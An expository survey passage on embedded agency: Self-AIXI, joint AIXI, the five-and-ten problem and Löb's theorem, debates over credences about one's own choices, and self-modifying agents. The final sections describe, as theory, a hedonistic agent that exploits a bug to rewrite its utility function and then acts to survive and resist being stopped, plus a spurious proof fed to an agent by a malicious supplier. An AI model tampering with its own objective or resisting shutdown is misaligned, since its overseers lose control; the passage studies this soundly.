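The agents must also share the same oracle, although many are possible. For example, a machine might query the oracle about whether it will probably output 1, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. "Always yes" and "always no" are both correct answers, so the choice of oracle determines what the machine does, just as the predictor could determine the outcome by choosing which accurate prediction to announce. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify assuming that all players use the same oracle. They think the assumption is more reasonable when an agent is predicting itself, and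 suggest more speculatively that it might suit members of a common culture.

### Self-AIXI's doubts about itself

AIXI is uncertain about its environment, but it plans on the assumption that it will choose the best action at every later step. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, describes an agent, Self-AIXI, that is also uncertain about its own policy. They wanted to replace AIXI's exhaustive planning with learning, not to put the agent inside its environment.

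Self-AIXI keeps two weighted mixtures, ξ for the environments it might be in and ζ for the policies it might be following. It updates ξ on its percepts and ζ on its own past actions. Given a history *h*, its next action is

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a Q_{\xi}^{\zeta}(h,a),$$

where *Q* is the expected future reward if the agent takes action *a* now, the environment responds as ξ predicts, and the agent's later actions are those that ζ predicts. The agent optimises only its next action and forecasts the rest. In tests of rough, computable versions, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

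Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected reward converges to AIXI's, but only by assuming that its policy is "sensible off-policy", a technical condition on what would happen after actions the agent doesn't take. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, argues that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, and illustrates the problem with an agent on an island. The agent can swim to a second island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 5, reaching the other island 10 and drowning 0. AIXI would plan to jump in and swim. Self-AIXI has never been in the water. If it assigns a probability of only 0.4 to choosing to swim once it is there, jumping has an expected value of 4, so it stays put and never learns that it would have swum.

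Kim and Lee remove the assumption by making Self-AIXI occasionally act at random, as their own agent AIQI does. They prove that this version is nearly optimal in the long run if its beliefs contain a grain of truth. Catt and colleagues had also left open which set of policies would contain Self-AIXI's own. Wyeth and colleagues answered this with the set of policies that a machine with a reflective oracle can compute.

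An agent can benefit from doubting itself. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because it always plans to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn that it misbehaves in them. But the same capacity for doubt keeps the swimmer on its island, and Wyeth suspects that this trade-off is unavoidable.

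### Learning from one's own actions

Because Self-AIXI updates its two mixtures separately, it learns nothing about its environment from its own actions except through their effects. But an embedded agent's actions can also be evidence about other things, such as what a near-copy of the agent will do. Hutter suggested early on that the agent's actions could also be treated as random variables, drawn from the same universal prior as its percepts. Wyeth and Hutter develop this idea into *joint AIXI*, in which each hypothesis is a single program that generates the whole history of actions and percepts.

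Joint AIXI's own actions may not be computable, so its hypotheses may not include a program that generates them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use a very simple environment in which the agent sends 0 or 1 and the environment returns the same digit. They prove that for some sequences of actions, the probability joint AIXI gives to the right digit falls below some fixed level less than 1 infinitely often. Ordinary AIXI avoids this problem because it takes its actions as given and predicts only the percepts.

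The universal prior's probabilities for the next digit can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Normalisation fixes this by dividing each probability by their sum, so 0.6 for a 0 and 0.2 for a 1 become 0.75 and 0.25. With this change, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that keeps returning percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions.

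Nobody knows whether the repair also works for environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it probably doesn't. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose the troublesome actions for itself, so the failure may never occur in practice. But nobody has proved that the unrepaired agent learns to act well in reasonable environments.

If the hypotheses include machines with a reflective oracle, the agent's own policy can be among them and the usual convergence results apply again. Wyeth also shows that, in this setting, the probabilities that joint beliefs and Self-AIXI's separate beliefs give to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore approximately learn that its actions and its environment are connected, and one that starts with joint beliefs can learn that they aren't. But the constant may be very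 large, so the two agents could act differently for a long time. Wyeth's post includes a theorem on when an agent with joint beliefs acts almost optimally, but Wyeth has since marked the proof as broken.

### Universes that include the agent

Meulemans and colleagues base a more general theory on joint prediction. An *embedded Bayesian agent* has beliefs about "universes", each of which specifies how the agent and everything around it will behave. After each step, the agent updates on both its own action and its percept. If the true universe is among its hypotheses, its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even when the other agents in that universe are also learning.

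That condition is again a grain of truth, and Meulemans and colleagues show that agents can satisfy it. They use reflective oracles to construct universal agents whose hypotheses include all computable universes and universes containing agents like themselves. These agents can predict one another consistently through any number of layers of "I predict that you predict".

Joint beliefs can change what an agent does. Suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its twin. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the agent's credence *q* that its twin will cooperate doesn't depend on its own action, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 3*q* + 1, so it defects. If the agent is 90% confident that its twin will make the same choice it does, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.3, so it cooperates.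 Meulemans and colleagues' agents reason in this second way, as evidential decision theory recommends.

The universal prior favors such beliefs because a universe with two copies of an agent has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents. If each agent's program is 1,000 bits long, two unrelated programs take 2,000 bits, while two copies take 1,000 bits plus a short instruction to use the program twice.

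Embedded Bayesian agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth converge to an approximate *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions are correlated with those of others. Meulemans and colleagues also define an *embedded equilibrium*, which is based on the true similarities between the agents, but the convergence result covers only the subjective kind. An agent can therefore be in equilibrium while mistaken about what its twin would have done if the agent had acted differently.

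### Agents with limited capacity

Self-AIXI with a universal prior, joint AIXI, Meulemans and colleagues' universal agents, and the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle are all computationally unbounded. They have beliefs about themselves, but never run out of memory or time. Wyeth doubts that the theory of AIXI can deal directly with bounded rationality, since an agent with that much computing power would never need a calculator or a scratchpad. He also sees a risk that the study of unbounded embedded agents could be a "theory of nothing", because any agent inside a computationally bounded universe must itself be bounded.

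Lewandowski and colleagues instead start with an agent that is a finite region of a world like the Game of Life. Some of its cells receive inputs, some give outputs and the rest hold its internal state. All of the agent's computation happens through the world's own laws. The grid is infinite, so the world is always larger than the agent.

Such an *embedded automaton* can still fit the input-output picture. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if nothing reaches its internal cells except through its inputs, it interacts with the rest of the grid just as a separate agent interacts with an environment it can only partly observe. But this condition is demanding, and Demski and Garrabrant describe embedded agents as having no well-defined input or output channels.

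The automaton is limited by its number of internal states. With ten binary cells, it can be in 1,024 states. Suppose it has to read 11 digits, each 0 or 1, and then repeat them. There are 2,048 possible strings, so at least two must leave it in the same state and lead to the same output. Adding an eleventh cell might let it pass this test, but it would fail with 12 digits. For any finite automaton, there are input-output sequences it can't produce.

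Lewandowski and colleagues measure what an agent can do within this limit by its *interactivity*, which is

$$K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour}),$$

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the behaviour, with or without the past as an input. An automaton that always outputs 0 scores close to zero because its future is simple. One that outputs coin tosses also scores close to zero, because its past is no help in predicting its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from experience. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an automaton's capacity limits the highest score it can reach, and that an agent that estimates interactivity from its own prediction errors does worse than it could if it stops learning.

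The agent has to estimate *K* because no program can compute it in general. For a finite automaton, someone could in principle find the exact value by trying every program, but that would take more computing resources than the automaton has.

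## Knowing one's own choice before making it

Suppose Emmy can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill from a table, and she cares only about how much money she gets. She is a program, has read her own source code, and is logically omniscient. Her code and inputs together entail her output, just as the definition of π entails its quintillionth digit, so she knows which bill she will take before she has compared them.

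Demski and Garrabrant point out that a Bayesian agent that has credences about everything, and knows its own source code, ought to be certain of its own action. Alexei is just as omniscient but doesn't face this problem, because none of his hypotheses mentions him. Savage's framework avoids it too, since it gives the agent no credences about its own acts.

This certainty makes it hard to choose. Evidential decision theory values taking the $10 by credences of the form

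$$P(\text{gets } 10\mid \text{takes } 10)=\frac{P(\text{gets } 10\text{ and takes } 10)}{P(\text{takes } 10)}.$$

If Emmy is certain that she will take the $5, the top and bottom of the fraction for the $10 are both zero, so the expected utility of taking the $10 is undefined. If she is certain that she will take the $10, the same thing happens to the $5. She then gets the right bill, but she can't use the formula to show why it is better. The embedded Bayesian agents of the previous section also condition on their own actions, so they need some doubt about what they will do.

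An agent that reasons by proof never divides by zero, but it has trouble with conditionals about actions it doesn't take. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If Emmy takes the $5, then "if Emmy takes the $10, she gets $10" is true, but so is "if Emmy takes the $10, she gets nothing".

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how much harm this can do with two short programs. The agent's program, *A*, works as follows:

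1. Spend a long but limited time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if *A* returns 5, then *U* returns *x*, and if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If the search finds such a proof with *x* greater than *y*, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

The world's program, *U*, returns 10 if *A* returns 10, and 5 if *A* returns 5. Each program can refer to the other's code by quining.

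If the search is long enough, *A* always takes the $5. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is surprising because the $5 bill is worth less, so it seems the search should find no proof that it is worth more and *A* should take the $10 by default.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that says "this sentence is provable" is in fact provable. Löb's answer covers any theory that includes enough arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic. If the theory proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*", then it also proves *P*. In symbols, where □ means "it is provable that",

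$$\Box(\Box P\rightarrow P)\rightarrow\Box P.$$

Henkin's sentence is equivalent to the statement that it is provable, so the theory proves "if the sentence is provable, then it is true". By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves the sentence.

An article in *Inference* explains why Löb's theorem is surprising. If a theory's axioms are sound, everything it proves is true, so "if *P* is provable, then *P*" is true for every *P*. But the theory can prove this conditional only when it can already prove *P*. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. When *P* is a contradiction, the conditional amounts to "no contradiction is provable", so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

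The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Suppose the theory proves "if *P* is provable, then *P*".

1. Construct a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *P*".
2. If *S* is provable, then "if *S* is provable, then *P*" is provable as well. So is "*S* is provable", because the theory can check its own proofs. Together these give a proof of *P*. The theory can follow this argument, so it proves "if *S* is provable, then *P* is provable".
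3. Combining this with the starting assumption, the theory proves "if *S* is provable, then *P*".
4. That sentence is equivalent to *S*, so the theory has now proved *S*.
5. It can therefore prove "*S* is provable", and from line 3 it gets *P*.

Besides self-reference, the argument uses three facts about provability set out in *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of logic course notes. If the theory proves a statement, it also proves that the statement is provable. If "*A* implies *B*" and *A* are both provable, so is *B*. Finally, the theory proves that if a statement is provable, then it is provable that the statement is provable.

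If "provable" is replaced with "known", these conditions become familiar assumptions about an ideal knower. She knows every theorem; if she knows *P* and knows that *P* implies *Q*, she knows *Q*; and when she knows something, she knows that she knows it. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy these conditions and become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. The logics of knowledge have the axiom "if she knows *P*, then *P*" for every *P*, so Löb's theorem makes every sentence a theorem, including contradictions. The usual logic of belief has only the weaker assumption that nobody believes a contradiction, but this is still enough to make it inconsistent. The first two conditions are forms of logical omniscience, so logical omniscience is part of what makes these logics unsafe for agents that reason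 about themselves.

### The proof that leads to five dollars

Let *P* be the sentence "if *A* returns 5, then *U* returns 5, and if *A* returns 10, then *U* returns 0". The second half looks false.

1. Suppose *P* has a proof that *A*'s search would find.
2. In this sentence *x* is 5 and *y* is 0, so *A* has found a proof with *x* greater than *y*. It returns 5.
3. *U* then returns 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
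4. *A* doesn't return 10, so the second half of *P* is true as well, because its condition is false.
5. Therefore, if *P* has such a proof, *P* is true. This argument uses only the code of the two programs, so *A*'s theory can prove it too.
6. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
7. *A* finds the proof and takes the $5.

The sixth step needs some care, because Löb's theorem allows proofs of any length and *A* stops searching at some point. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Roughly, if the search limit is large enough, a proof exists within it.

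Every line of the argument is true, and *A* has no false beliefs. It takes the $5 because it can prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. This is true only as a material conditional, which holds whenever its "if" part is false, and here that part is false because *A* takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof is valid. Experience doesn't help either, because *A* never takes the $10 and so never learns what it is worth.

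The kind of self-fulfilling proof that costs *A* five dollars can also help programs avoid mutual defection. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) describes a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the opponent will cooperate. When two copies play each other, a proof that they cooperate would make them cooperate. If the search limit is high enough, the bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists, so both copies find it and cooperate.

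The five-and-ten programs may seem rigged, since *A* takes the $5 whenever it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. Demski and Garrabrant accept this and consider a fairer agent, which looks for any proof of what the two actions lead to, shortest first, and then takes the better action. This agent takes the $10, because the true values have a very short proof. But if *U* is replaced by a long, convoluted program that provably does the same thing, proving the true values requires working through all of its code. A spurious proof can bypass that code and stay short, so the fairer agent finds it first.

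### What dropping logical omniscience leaves

*A* isn't logically omniscient, since it knows only what it can prove in a limited time, yet it still takes the wrong bill. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that logical omniscience makes the problem unavoidable, but that rejecting omniscience doesn't remove it. An omniscient agent that knows its own code necessarily knows what it will do. A limited agent may still deduce its action, or it may learn it in other ways. It might notice that it has taken the left-hand path on each of the last thousand mornings, or a reliable predictor might tell it what it is about to do.

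People are often in this position without harm. Someone choosing between $5 and $10 knows she will take the $10. If she asks what would happen if she took the $5, she can consider the money alone, and the answer is easy. If she also considers herself, the answer may be strange, such as "I'd have to be blind", but she still sees that the $5 is worse. *A* makes an equally strange prediction about the bill it doesn't take, but that bill is the better one. Demski and Garrabrant admit they don't know what people do differently.

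### A little doubt about the hardware

An obvious remedy is to deny that any real agent is ever certain of its own action. It may know its source code perfectly, but it can't be certain that the computer will run it correctly. Every action then has a positive probability, and the division by zero disappears.

The resulting values can still be absurd. Suppose a robot comes to a fork where the left path is worth 5 and the right path is worth 10. It is confident that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits, an event with a probability of one in a million. A damaged robot might go right, but it would then do many other foolish things and end up with −100. Given that the robot goes right, it is almost certainly damaged, so the expected utility of going right is about −100. The robot therefore goes left, as it expected, even though its credences obey all the rules and the better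 path was safe.

The robot calculates what it would mean to find itself on the right-hand path, but it needed to know what the path would be like for a robot that is working properly. Doubt about the situation doesn't block the spurious proof either, because an agent that is only 95% certain it faces the five-and-ten problem can go through the same steps by assuming that it does.

### Exploring at random

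If an agent sometimes takes each action at random, it can learn from experience what each one leads to. This is called *epsilon-exploration*, after the Greek letter that usually stands for the small probability of a random action. An agent that takes the $10 in one round out of a hundred will soon learn that it gets $10 when it does so.

The exploration has to be unpredictable to the agent itself. If the agent could tell which rounds were random, it could treat them as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing about the other rounds. If it could prove that it wouldn't explore this round, it could again use the fact that it won't take the $10 to prove things about taking it. Demski and Garrabrant therefore suggest that an agent that is too sure of its action should take a different one. This often works in repeated problems, as long as the agent's hypotheses are good enough for it to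 learn from the results.

Learning from exploration fails when an action has different consequences as an accident than as a habit. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. Suppose the job is worth 50 to the agent, and stealing from the employer adds another 100. If the agent steals only when it explores, the interviewer may decide that such rare thefts don't matter and hire the agent. The agent then finds that the jobs in which it stole were worth 150 and the others 50, and concludes that it should always steal. But the next interviewer will see the new policy in the agent's code and turn it away, so it will earn nothing.

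The agent's data were accurate, but they came from occasions when the theft was a surprise. This remedy hides the agent's choice from the agent but not from the interviewer. The same difficulty can arise wherever something in the environment resembles the agent or predicts it, as in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins.

### Choosing a policy in advance

If others respond to an agent's policy, the agent could evaluate whole policies instead of single actions. Under *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, an agent should do whatever it would have committed to before learning anything about its situation.

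Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with a card game. Alice gets a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability *p* that the card is high. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses *p*² dollars if the card is low and (1 − *p*)² dollars if it is high, so he does best by announcing his true credence. He can't see Alice, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

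| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards only | $0 | $1 | 50 cents |
| Never show a card | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents |

Suppose Alice has a low card. If she shows it, Bob announces 0 and she loses nothing, so showing it seems best. But if Alice is someone who shows her low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, and she loses a dollar whenever she has a high one. If she never shows a card, Bob learns nothing and announces one half, which costs her 25 cents each time. Before the deal, she would want to commit to never showing a card.

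An updateless agent doesn't need the commitment. It keeps a low card hidden because that is part of the best policy, and pays 25 cents that it could have saved by revealing the card. It accepts this loss for the sake of a case it already knows hasn't happened, in which it holds a high card. Many people will find that hard to accept, as they may with a player who sees a million pounds in the blue box and leaves the visible £1,000 behind. But the policy costs half as much on average as revealing low cards, and it is the only way for Alice to keep a secret from somebody who knows how she thinks.

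The theory works in the card game because Alice can foresee everything that might happen. There are two cards, and she knows how Bob would respond to each policy. In general, the earlier self must be able to list every situation the agent might face and judge every policy for dealing with it, as in Savage's "Look before you leap" principle. A Bayesian whose starting credences cover every possibility can do this. But an embedded agent keeps thinking of new possibilities, and its earlier self can't have planned for situations it had never thought of.

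Updateless choice is even harder for an agent that is not logically omniscient. Such an agent discovers theorems over time, and its earlier self would have needed a plan for each discovery, including those it couldn't yet understand. Demski and Garrabrant list combining updateless choice with logical uncertainty as an open problem.

Choosing a policy doesn't remove the original difficulty either, because an agent still has to work out what would happen under the policies it won't adopt. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, a forum post that credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent modelled on updateless decision theory. The agent checks a proof supplied from outside and, if the proof validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. A malicious supplier can give it a spurious proof, which passes the check because the agent's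 response makes its conclusion true.

Readers of the five-and-ten problem easily see that *A* should take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant explain that this is because readers view the problem from outside. Readers can imagine replacing *A* with another program that takes the $10, and *U* would then return 10. To do this, they must have already divided the world into an agent and an environment in which that agent can be replaced. *A* does not start with this division, because it finds only two programs, one of which is itself.

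### Credences about one's own options

Philosophers reached a similar problem by asking whether people can predict their own choices while deliberating. Since at least the 1950s, some have held that nobody can be certain of a choice she is still making. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi went further and held that she should have no credence about it at all.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, argues that a theory explaining people's choices has no reason to include their credences about their present options, because those credences make no difference to what they choose. A person chooses the act whose results she likes best, however probable she thinks the act is. If someone says in the summer that he is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, Spohn takes him to mean that he doesn't expect to face a choice in which shorts would be best.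 The remark would be out of place when he is actually deciding what to wear in January.

Spohn's second argument is about the usual measure of a person's credence, which is the price she will pay for a bet as a fraction of its payout. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs the argument with numbers. Suppose walking to work is worth 4 less to someone than taking the bus. A bookmaker offers her a bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she walks. She would gain 5 from the bet, which is more than the 4 she loses by walking, so she buys it and walks. If the bet costs 4 and pays 6, she would gain only 2, so she refuses it and takes the bus. The price is two thirds of the payout in both cases. Her decision depends on the size of the gain, so her willingness to bet doesn't reveal a credence.

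Levi (2007) restates a different betting argument of his own in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, a reply to Rabinowicz. In the case of the two bills, a bookmaker offers Emmy a ticket that pays $1 if she takes the $10, and she decides about the ticket and the bill together. She can buy the ticket at any price up to $1, take the $10, and be no worse off than if she had refused the ticket. If her credence that she will take the $10 is the highest fraction of the payout that she will pay for the ticket, it must be 1. But Levi holds that an option is available only while the agent regards it as a serious possibility. If Emmy is certain that she will take the $10, the $5 is no longer an option, and the theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi concludes that an agent should have no credences, while deliberating, about which option she will choose.

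### Three replies

Rabinowicz objects that the walker buys the first bet only if she is sure that she will walk once she has bought it. If she has doubts, she may refuse, because she could lose the 10. To be sure that she will walk, she has to be certain that she will act rationally, and therefore certain of what she will choose. This is more self-knowledge than Spohn could allow her.

Against Levi, he argues that someone can be willing to do two things together without being willing to do one of them on its own. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure that he will swerve. Similarly, Emmy might pay a dollar for the ticket as part of a plan to take the $10, but not if she had any doubt that she would take the $10. Levi answers that in his example the ticket and the bill are a single choice under her control, so there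 is no room for doubt. An agent who is offered the ticket by itself, and has no control over which bill she takes, may well have a credence about which it will be, but then she isn't deliberating.

Levi seems right about his own example, but Rabinowicz draws a different lesson from it. He accepts that betting prices can't measure credences about one's present options, because the offer of a bet gives the agent a new reason to act. He infers that credences and betting prices need not match. To show that some connection remains, he describes an agent who promises to buy or sell a ticket at a stated price, whichever the other party demands. If the ticket pays $10 when she walks and the price is $7, she expects to lose by buying if her credence that she will walk is below 0.7, and by selling if it is above 0.7. If she has no idea whether she will have to buy or sell, the promise gives her no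 new motive to walk or not to walk. If she also judges the promise by its worst expected result, she will make it only if her credence is exactly 0.7. Rabinowicz admits that such conditions hardly ever occur, so the method would be of little use in practice.

He also asks why someone should give up a credence just because she has started to deliberate. She may have had good evidence yesterday about what she would choose today, and she still has it. The credence might even be useful, since she needn't spend much time on an unattractive option she is very unlikely to choose.

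In *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), James Joyce replies to Levi that credences about one's own acts are hard to measure but not incoherent. According to Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Joyce agrees that "I'll probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks that a person who deliberates becomes more confident that she will choose an act as the act comes to look better. This would be wishful thinking about almost anything else, but a belief about her own choice helps to make itself true, so the evidence for it grows along with it.

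*Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (Joyce 2009) discusses a case of Andy Egan's in which such credences matter. Someone is aiming a gun at a bad king. Shooting and hitting him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. In her population, 30% of people have a brain lesion that makes their hands tremble, so they always miss. The lesion also gives 70% of them the nerve to shoot. People without the lesion never miss, but only 10% of them shoot.

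With a credence of 0.3 that she has the lesion, shooting has a causal expected utility of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, so it looks better than holding back, which is worth 0. But 75% of those who shoot have the lesion. As she becomes confident that she will shoot, the value of shooting falls towards 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 10 = −5. If she then decides against it, she has evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, and shooting looks good again. Joyce holds that she should act only when her credences have taken all this evidence into account. Her credences settle when she gives the lesion a credence of 0.5, which makes shooting worth 0 as well. Depending on how she updates, her credence that she will shoot is then 0.4 or 0.6, and she may rationally shoot or hold back.

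Spohn himself noticed a consequence of his view that makes this case awkward for it. If an event *E* is more likely given an act *A* than given its alternative, then

$$P(A)=\frac{P(E)-P(E\mid\text{not }A)}{P(E\mid A)-P(E\mid\text{not }A)}.$$

Suppose a player in Newcomb's problem has a credence of 0.95 that the million is there given that she takes one box, and 0.05 given that she takes both. If her overall credence in the million is 0.68, her credence that she will take one box has to be (0.68 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.7. To have no credence about her choice, she must have none about the million either. A causal decision theorist can still choose in Newcomb's problem without that credence, since taking both boxes is better by £1,000 whatever it is. But without a credence about shooting, the person with the gun can't have one about the lesion, and the causal value of shooting depends on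 that credence.

Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), objects to such gaps in general. They threaten the usual formula for conditional probability, which divides by the credence in the condition. They also threaten conditionalisation, because credences would vanish when deliberation began and reappear when it ended without the agent's conditionalising on anything. He also finds it odd that onlookers may have credences about a choice when the person making it, who usually has the best evidence, may not. In one of his examples, a man choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq knows that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. On Spohn's view, he can have no credence about whether she will worry.

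Liu and Price (2019) reply in *Heart of DARCness* that such gaps are common. If Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, and is now pacing the garden with a new piece of evidence, it would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident. She is between credences, as is someone making a decision. They add that a person normally answers "what do I believe?" by thinking about the world rather than by examining herself. Similarly, if a guest house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast this morning, and then whether he expects to order it, the guest goes back to the first question to answer the second.

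They also think much of the dispute is about words. A phone that has recorded all the guest's breakfasts could give a probability that he will order toast, and anyone who counts the phone as part of the guest can say that he has a credence. But the phone doesn't decide what he orders. This helps separate predicting from deciding, though it doesn't remove the difficulty over the lesion, where the agent must predict her own choice to know what it would cause.

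### A hole where the agent was

Spohn's position restores the separation between agent and environment that Emmy lacked. He prefers Peter Fishburn's model, in which each available act has its own probabilities for the consequences. The model assigns no probabilities to the acts themselves, so it never requires dividing by zero. In its table for the two bills, taking the $5 yields $5 and taking the $10 yields $10. Alexei has the same kind of table for each of his games. The agent may be part of the world, but she is outside her own model for as long as she deliberates, because the model leaves out her choice.

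The position is attractive as an account of human deliberation, since people seem to choose by looking outwards at the options. It requires conditional credences that don't depend on a credence in the condition. Frank Ramsey thought it evident that people have these, and Liu and Price point out that several later philosophers have treated conditional probability as basic. But the position assumes that the agent already has the right table. *A* has only the code of two programs, and to derive "taking the $10 yields $10" from that code, it would first have to solve the five-and-ten problem.

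The position is also incompatible with logical omniscience in an agent that knows its own code and inputs. Such an agent can't avoid predicting its choice, because its action follows from what it knows. By Levi's standard, it never has more than one option, so it never has anything to decide. An agent with limited reasoning powers can avoid predicting its choice, but only if it doesn't work out the answer and disregards its own habits and any predictor who tells it what it will do.

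## Self-modification

Alexei can use his controller to change the game but not himself. AIXI's actions can't change its own program either, so neither agent has to decide whether to modify itself. Emmy does, because she can use a soldering iron on her own circuits as well as on other objects.

An action is a *self-modification* if it changes the agent's own future policy, beliefs or utility function. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts with an agent separate from its environment and splits each of its actions into two parts. One part, such as a button press, goes to the environment. The other names the policy that will choose the agent's next action. An agent that always names its current policy never modifies itself. In a variant, the second part names the agent's next utility function, which its next version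 acts to maximise.

Some policies can't have names. If every policy had one, a policy would be a rule for choosing among all policies, and there are always more such rules than policies to choose among. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. When Alexei switches to button B because A didn't pay, he is still following his original policy, which specified what to do in that case.

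The model also assumes that the environment's responses, and the utility of what happens, depend only on the part of each action that goes to the environment. The program the agent is running therefore affects them only through that part of its actions.

### Three ways to value a modification

Before an agent installs a new version of itself, it has to estimate the results. It can judge them by its current utility function or by the one it will have afterward. It can also assume that its later actions will follow its current policy or the new one. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these two choices.

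| Agent | Judges the future by | Expects later actions to come from |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | its future utility function | its current policy (the new one would lead to the same problem) |
| Ignorant | its current utility function | its current policy |
| Realistic | its current utility function | the policy it installs |

Let π be the current policy and π′ the new one. Let *u* be the utility of the next result by the current utility function, and *u′* its utility by the new one. The three agents value an action as follows:

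$$\begin{aligned}Q_{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u'+\gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\ Q_{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u+\gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\ Q_{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb{E}\,[\,u+\gamma V^{\pi'}\,]\end{aligned}$$

*V* is the value of everything after the next result if the policy in the superscript makes the choices. Each agent calculates *V* in the same way as the first term. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later utilities count for less.

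Suppose a machine pays 0.8 for each press of button A and nothing for B. An agent gets two presses, its utility is the amount it wins, and it doesn't discount future winnings. It presses A first and chooses which of three versions of itself will make the second press. The unchanged version will press A again. A damaged version will press B. A contented version has a utility function that gives 1 to every result, so it has no reason to prefer A, and it happens to press B.

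| Next version | Hedonistic value | Ignorant value | Realistic value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Damaged | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Contented | 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The realistic values are also what the agent would actually win. The hedonistic agent makes itself contented and wins half as much as it could have. The ignorant agent sees no difference between the versions, so if it picks one at random, it has a two-in-three chance of halving its winnings. The realistic agent does not modify itself.

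Everitt and colleagues prove that all three results hold in general. Utilities in their model never exceed 1, so a policy's value is at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A hedonistic agent reaches this maximum by giving itself a utility function that always returns 1. In their example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it type in a new utility function. Once it does, losing no longer lowers its utility. At worst, it acts only to survive and keep receiving high scores, and it could be hard to stop.

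An ignorant agent expects its current policy to make all its later choices, even after it installs a different successor. It therefore gives the same value to two policies that do the same thing in the world now but install different successors, because the environment responds identically to both. According to "Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents", agents built with a dualistic world view, in which actions can never affect the agent itself, are typically ignorant. If somebody added a button to Alexei's controller that rewired his brain, he would treat it as a button that did nothing. AIXI makes the same mistake when it keeps returning to the rooms where radiation corrupts its memory.

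If the realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts also acts optimally by the original utility function. Suppose it considers a successor that would act badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this flaw lowers the expected value of installing that successor. Keeping the current policy avoids this loss, so an optimal agent won't install the flawed one. The same argument then applies to whichever policy it does install. A successor may still differ from the original in harmless ways, such as making the same choices with less computation or behaving badly in situations that will never arise.

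### Ties, and what the theorem leaves out

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result. His agent also chooses its next policy along with each action. He assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can't read or write its program, and that it changes its policy only for a strict improvement. He concludes that it never changes its policy. If another policy were strictly better now, it would also have to be strictly better after some later observation. But the original policy already makes the best choice there, including the choice of next policy.

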